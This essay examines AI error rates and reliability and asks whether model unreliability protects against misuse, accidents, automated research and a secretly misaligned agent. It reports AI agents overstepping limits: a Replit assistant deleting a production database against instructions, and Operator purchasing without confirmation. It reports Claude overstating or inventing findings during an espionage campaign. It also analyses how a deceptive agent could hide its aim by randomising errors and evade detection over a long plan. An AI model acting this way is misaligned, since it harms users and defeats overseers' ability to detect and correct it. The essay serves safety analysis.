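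Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion weights and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion on trivia and science questions. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 of a model's answers to the same question had the same meaning. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones or slightly more. One model always named aluminum as the lightest widely used structural metal, when the answer is magnesium. Tan and colleagues found the same mistake on many websites.

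This fits what Hägele and colleagues saw on easy questions, where larger models also became less incoherent. The two studies differ mainly in their tasks. Scale removes most of the variation in answers to a short factual question but not the consistent errors, whereas a long problem has more points where two runs can diverge.

### Slips and goals

Capable models therefore still make random errors, especially on long tasks, and repeating a task can reveal them. But repetition alone is a poor safeguard, because a large share of errors recur in every run. Asking a different model exposes some of these repeated errors. Tan and colleagues found that other models shared at most 29 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors, though the models tested on Colombian law agreed on wrong answers far more often.

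This evidence reveals little about a system's goals, because a model can err consistently without having a wrong goal. The model that named aluminum, for example, wasn't trying to promote the metal. RobertM makes the same point about the small networks that imitated an optimizer, whose bias came from a lack of ability.

Inconsistent errors are also weak evidence that a system has no wrong goal. One commenter defended the paper by arguing that a capable agent with a wrong goal would pursue it steadily, so its failures should be consistent, whereas ordinary mistakes can go in any direction. On this view, varied failures count slightly against such a goal. But a capable agent with a hidden goal would still answer a chemistry question as well as it could, so its errors there would reflect only the limits of its knowledge.

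Hägele and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They divide bias into two parts, a model's departure from its training goal and that goal's departure from what people wanted. They think the second part was not meaningful in their tasks. They still expect badly chosen training goals to produce consistent failures and recommend more work on reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the intended job.

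One of the authors also rejected RobertM's claim that the paper ignores deceptive systems, arguing that such a system would reliably bring about an unwanted outcome and so would show up as bias. Whether it would show up as bias depends on what the tester scores. Suppose an agent wants to hide personal spending and files 1 percent of an office's other receipts under travel, chosen at random so that an auditor won't notice a pattern. If a tester scores each receipt separately, the agent's incoherence is 99 percent, even though every error serves the same purpose. If the tester instead counts how many of 10,000 such receipts are filed under travel, the total will be close to 100 in every run, and its incoherence will be about 1 percent. An auditor could notice the purpose only by adding up the errors, and a test made of unrelated questions has no such total.

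## Which dangers depend on exact execution

How much the errors of language models protect people depends on the kind of harm. An agent that hides its spending among thousands of receipts can still succeed after a few accidental mistakes, but a plan in which every step has to work the first time fails after one. Two well-known accounts of advanced AI start from opposite expectations about these errors.

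### Two expectations

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) lists ways a mind running on a computer could outdo people. It could think faster and consider more things at once. It could copy itself for little more than the cost of the hardware, and it might never have human biases or get bored. It could also design mental modules for particular jobs, which Sotala expected to work much better than general-purpose thinking.

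AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints a similar list from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to work in parallel and can perform only about a hundred sequential operations a second. Bostrom thought many tasks would go far better if fast sequential processing complemented the brain's pattern matching. He also expected digital minds to have larger memories and to benefit from reliable, high-precision parts.

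That comes close to predicting a human-like mind with a computer's exactness, though neither writer promises perfect recall or arithmetic. Language models already run on the reliable components Bostrom had in mind. When a model drops a carry in a sum, the chip has multiplied as designed, and the mistake comes from the weights. A model that calls a code interpreter has the combination he hoped for, but it can still translate the problem into code incorrectly.

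In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a "capability-reliability gap" between what a system can do and what people can depend on it to do. Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly they could learn on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same gap has held back AI agents for tasks such as booking travel.

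Narayanan and Kapoor apply a similar argument to misalignment, meaning AI that acts against the intent of its developer or user. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws on the way, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. When agents learn by maximizing a single, possibly badly chosen objective over a long period, Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended settings.

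The essay also discusses accidents, misuse and social harms such as rising inequality, so it doesn't claim that AI is harmless. It explicitly leaves out military AI. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still argues that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement (AI that keeps making better AI).

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, running each task five times. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only a little.

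Rabanser and colleagues designed their reliability measures to be independent of accuracy, so these results don't show that newer models fail about as often as old ones. One measure scores each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in 90 percent of runs on every task scores 0.64. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth scores 1, and so does an agent that fails every run. For many dangers, the failure rate matters more than this kind of consistency.

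In *New Paper*, a summary of an earlier draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think accuracy would have to reach 99.9 to 99.999 percent before reliability stopped being a concern in high-stakes autonomous work. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level. They expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before, so they reject a straight-line projection of their results, which they admit would reach perfect reliability in three years.

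### Four questions

A requirement of 99.9 percent makes sense for an agent running an industrial plant, but a swindler sending out a million messages can manage with far less. Four questions help to separate such cases:

1. How many steps must be right?
2. Can anyone notice and repair an error before it does damage?
3. Is it possible to try again after a failure?
4. Does one slip end the whole effort?

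Repetition lowers the chance that every step of a plan works, but raises the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. A plan with 100 steps, each with a 1 percent chance of an irreparable error, succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent. An attempt with a 1 percent chance of success, made 300 times, succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95 percent.

Repeated attempts can also make a long plan more likely to succeed at least once, up to a point. The table compares a single attempt with 300 independent attempts at a 100-step plan in which a mistake at any step makes the attempt fail.

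| Per-step accuracy | One attempt succeeds | At least one of 300 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | practically certain |
| 95% | 0.6% | 83% |
| 90% | 0.003% | 0.8% |

Repairing errors helps even more. If someone fixes 99 of every 100, the 37 percent in the table becomes 99 percent.

The figures for repeated attempts assume that the attempts are independent. If a method has a 1 percent chance of working everywhere and otherwise works nowhere, 300 attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. The fourth question matters for a similar reason. A burglar with many doors to try gets only one attempt if the first door sets off an alarm that locks the rest.

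Here is a rough classification of four dangers:

| Danger | Steps that must be right | Repair | Repetition | Does one slip end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse against many targets | Some, for each target | Often possible | Cheap | Seldom |
| Accident in delegated work | Every step that could do lasting damage | Depends on the step | Adds to the risk | The slip is the harm |
| Automated AI research | Few, for a typical experiment | Good where results are measurable | Cheap for small experiments | Seldom |
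| An agent pursuing its own aims for a long time | Possibly thousands | Partial | Perhaps none after discovery | Possibly |

### Espionage with an unreliable model

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case of misuse. The company detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

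Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, including surveying networks, finding and exploiting weaknesses, and sorting stolen data. At peak times it carried out several operations a second. People chose the targets and approved the most important moves, such as going from surveying a network to breaking into it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operators for two to ten minutes.

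Claude also made mistakes that hampered the attackers. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check every finding, and Anthropic concluded that such hallucinations remained an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

These errors were only a limited obstacle to this attack, as one would expect from the four questions. The target's own computer exposes a made-up password as soon as somebody tries it. An overstated discovery takes longer to check, because someone has to know what is already public. Failure at one target also didn't stop the group from attacking the others. If each intrusion had a 10 percent chance of success and the targets were independent, the chance of at least one success in 30 targets would be about 96 percent.

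Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them over the following ten days, but too late to make the campaign fail. By then several intrusions had succeeded, and there was evidence that the group had handed its access to other teams.

Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported researchers' doubts about the 80 to 90 percent figure. Even if the figure is right, it measures only Claude's share of the work. The few minutes of human review covered the decisions where a mistake would have mattered most, so the campaign isn't evidence of how well Claude would have done without that review.

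Cases from 2026 suggest that the problem has spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to the news site CyberScoop, they include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organizations and the production of exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) by a group of Chinese undergraduates. CyberScoop also reports that Anthropic believes AI has removed the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers had over lone criminals.

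The radio station WDBO quotes Anthropic as saying that these were its most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. They are therefore weak evidence of how often such attempts succeed, but they do suggest that hallucination doesn't keep models out of serious attacks. Models released in late 2026 still guess at many facts, so attackers probably still have to check their output.

Anthropic separately analyzed 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 and found that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now distinguishes high-risk actors from low-risk ones. This fits the experiments on long procedures, where the system around a model often mattered more than the model's error rate.

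A model's unreliability offers more protection against misuse when failed attempts are hard to make up for. An attacker who needs one particular, well-defended target can't move on to another after a failure, and some projects require months and expensive materials for each attempt. Even then, people working with the model can catch some of its errors.

### Accidents in delegated work

In delegated work the error itself is the danger, so the chance of harm grows with the number of tasks. If an agent has a 1 percent chance of doing serious damage on each task, it has a 95 percent chance of doing so at least once in 300 tasks.

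Rabanser and colleagues cite two accidents from 2025. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live production database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Neither accident required a long or exact plan. A single command can delete a database, and the damage remains even if the model gets every other step right.

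Princeton University's *Key Findings*, which summarizes the reliability project, distinguishes work that a person reviews from work that takes effect without review. Moderate reliability may be enough for a coding assistant whose suggestions a programmer reads, but a 90 percent success rate with unpredictable failures is unacceptable for an agent that manages a database on its own.

The kind of failure also matters. In the customer-service tests, Rabanser and colleagues found that the newest models broke rules much less often than older ones, and that most violations weren't severe. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common problem. To combine frequency and harm, they use the score

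1 − (chance of a violation) × (average severity of a violation),

where a minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a major one has a severity of 1. An agent with minor violations in 4 percent of tasks and an agent with major violations in 1 percent both score 0.99. But if a minor violation is a badly sorted list and a major one is a deleted database, nobody would consider these agents equally safe. Rabanser and colleagues recognize that averages can hide rare disasters, so they keep safety out of their overall reliability score.

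Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to prevent many accidents, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Market forces work best against errors that are frequent and easy to see. An agent that does something disastrous once in 10,000 tasks has a 90 percent chance of completing a 1,000-task trial without doing it. Some damage also goes unnoticed, as when models altered the contents of documents but left the number of entries the same.

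The Knight First Amendment Institute essay considers a much larger accident, in which a single agent controls almost every consumer device and causes catastrophic data loss. Narayanan and Kapoor regard that concentration of power as the bigger problem. The repeated errors found in recent models make this scenario more worrying, because a mistake that one copy makes on a particular input is likely to occur in many others.

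### Research that can afford to fail

Errors probably offer the least protection in AI research. Most experiments fail even when people run them, and a failed experiment usually wastes only time and computing power. If one proposed change in 100 would improve a model and a company can test 300 of them, it will probably find at least one that works. It can then build on that improvement.

In OpenAI's October 2026 mathematics release, the model got results on only about 9 percent of its problems, but the 372 new results are valuable however many problems it failed to solve.

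This approach depends on a good test. If 3 of the 300 changes help and the test wrongly approves 5 percent of the others, it will approve about 15 useless changes along with the good ones. A second, independent test with the same error rate would reduce the 15 to about one. So the agent proposing the changes can be very inexact, as long as the measurement that selects among them is reliable.

Some research doesn't meet this condition. A company can't repeat its largest training run 300 times, and there is no simple score for whether a model would behave well in a situation nobody has tested. If automated research goes faster where results are easy to measure, inexact agents could speed up capabilities work more than safety work.

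Agents' unreliability therefore does little to prevent the danger of recursive self-improvement, the exception that Narayanan allows for. The essay gives other reasons to expect slow progress, such as hardware limits and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas. Those reasons could still hold, but the reliability gap adds little to them.

### An agent with its own aims

The danger that depends most on exact execution is an agent that secretly pursues its own aims for months. If its plan has 1,000 steps and any slip would expose it for good, even 99.9 percent accuracy per step gives it only a 37 percent chance of finishing undetected. This is the strongest case for the view that badly directed agents will be ineffective before they are dangerous.

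How long that protection might last depends on how long a task agents can complete. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures task length by how long skilled people take. A model's time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put it at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimated that it doubles about every 3.6 months.

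Half the time is a low standard for a plan that allows no second attempt. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that a constant hazard could explain how success falls with task length. On this reading, an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50 percent horizon as its half-life. The horizon at any other success rate s is

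T(s) = T(50%) × ln(s) / ln(0.5).

The next table applies this formula to a half-life of 27 hours. Only the first horizon comes from METR's measurements.

| Required chance of success | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | about 8.7 hours |
| 90% | about 4.1 hours |
| 99% | about 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 2.3 minutes |

On this model, an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person more than three days would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks that take less than half an hour. This helps explain how AI models can be impressive in tests and still unfit to run a database unattended.

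The constant hazard is only an approximation, and experiments on long procedures show two ways it can fail. If the agent fails only once its errors build up to a threshold, as Raju and Netrapalli propose, success stays high for longer, and the 99 percent horizon could be well above 23 minutes. If some tasks are much more dangerous for the agent than others, success falls quickly at first and then levels off, so the 99 percent horizon would be shorter than that.

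The growth rate matters more than the exact figures. With a doubling every 3.6 months, horizons become ten times as long in a year. If the hazard is constant, failures on a task of fixed length would therefore fall about tenfold each year. This agrees with Rabanser and colleagues' expectation that each tenfold cut is about as hard as the last, though at this pace three cuts would take only three years.

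Suppose a plan needs a month of skilled work, or 160 hours, with no second chance. An agent with a half-life of 27 hours would succeed less than 2 percent of the time. A year later, with a half-life of about 270 hours, it would succeed about two times in three. METR's tasks are largely software problems, so we can't use this calculation to predict how an agent would fare against people trying to stop it. But it shows how quickly the safety that comes from a high error rate could disappear.

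Anthropic reported that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In its October 2026 review of the report, METR agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to safeguards or to training in good behavior, and described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

"Limited capabilities" covers more than execution errors, so the review doesn't directly support the claim that inexactness keeps people safe. But any safety that depends on what models can't do has to be reassessed with each new model.

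A dangerous agent may also not need to carry out a 1,000-step plan without error. One route Sotala describes is for an agent to earn money and buy computing power, and such an agent can recover from poor investments. Bostrom's list includes a "copy clan", a group of near-identical programs with a common goal. If one copy's failure left the others free to continue, the group could succeed with a plan that usually fails. But copies of today's models share many of their errors, so a thousand copies would amount to far fewer than a thousand independent attempts.

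The fourth question also depends on the people involved, because a slip ends a secret plan only if somebody notices it and takes it seriously. Models make so many innocent mistakes that people could mistake a revealing one for another hallucination.

### Rules that fail at some rate

Models can also make errors in following the rules that keep them safe. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests and stay within its instructions, and the model learns those rules in its weights, much as it learns to add. Nothing guarantees that it will follow them every time. Claude Sonnet 4's shifting answers about being disconnected show how unstable such behavior can be.

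At a large scale, even a very low error rate produces many failures. If a service handles a billion requests a day and one in 1,000 calls for a particular safety rule, a model that follows the rule 99.99 percent of the time will break it 100 times a day. Reducing that to one failure a year would require an error rate of about 1 in 365 million. Rabanser and colleagues cite a comparable target in civil aviation of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

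Many of the 100 daily failures would do no harm, perhaps because the user was only curious. The average can also hide a pattern, such as a rule that always fails on one kind of request.

A conventional program can enforce some rules exactly. If an agent's account lacks permission to delete a database, the agent can't use that account to delete it, whatever the model outputs. But no short program can enforce a rule such as "don't help anyone plan a fraud", for the same reason that a few lines of Python can't decide which expense category a receipt belongs to.

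Learned rules protect much better against a long harmful plan than against a single harmful act if their failures are independent. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each of which breaks a rule that fails 1 percent of the time. With independent failures, the model will carry out all ten steps about once in 10²⁰ attempts. But each violation may make the next more likely, as errors did in Sinha and colleagues' tests. If each violation makes the next 90 percent likely, the model will carry out the whole plan about once in 260 attempts.
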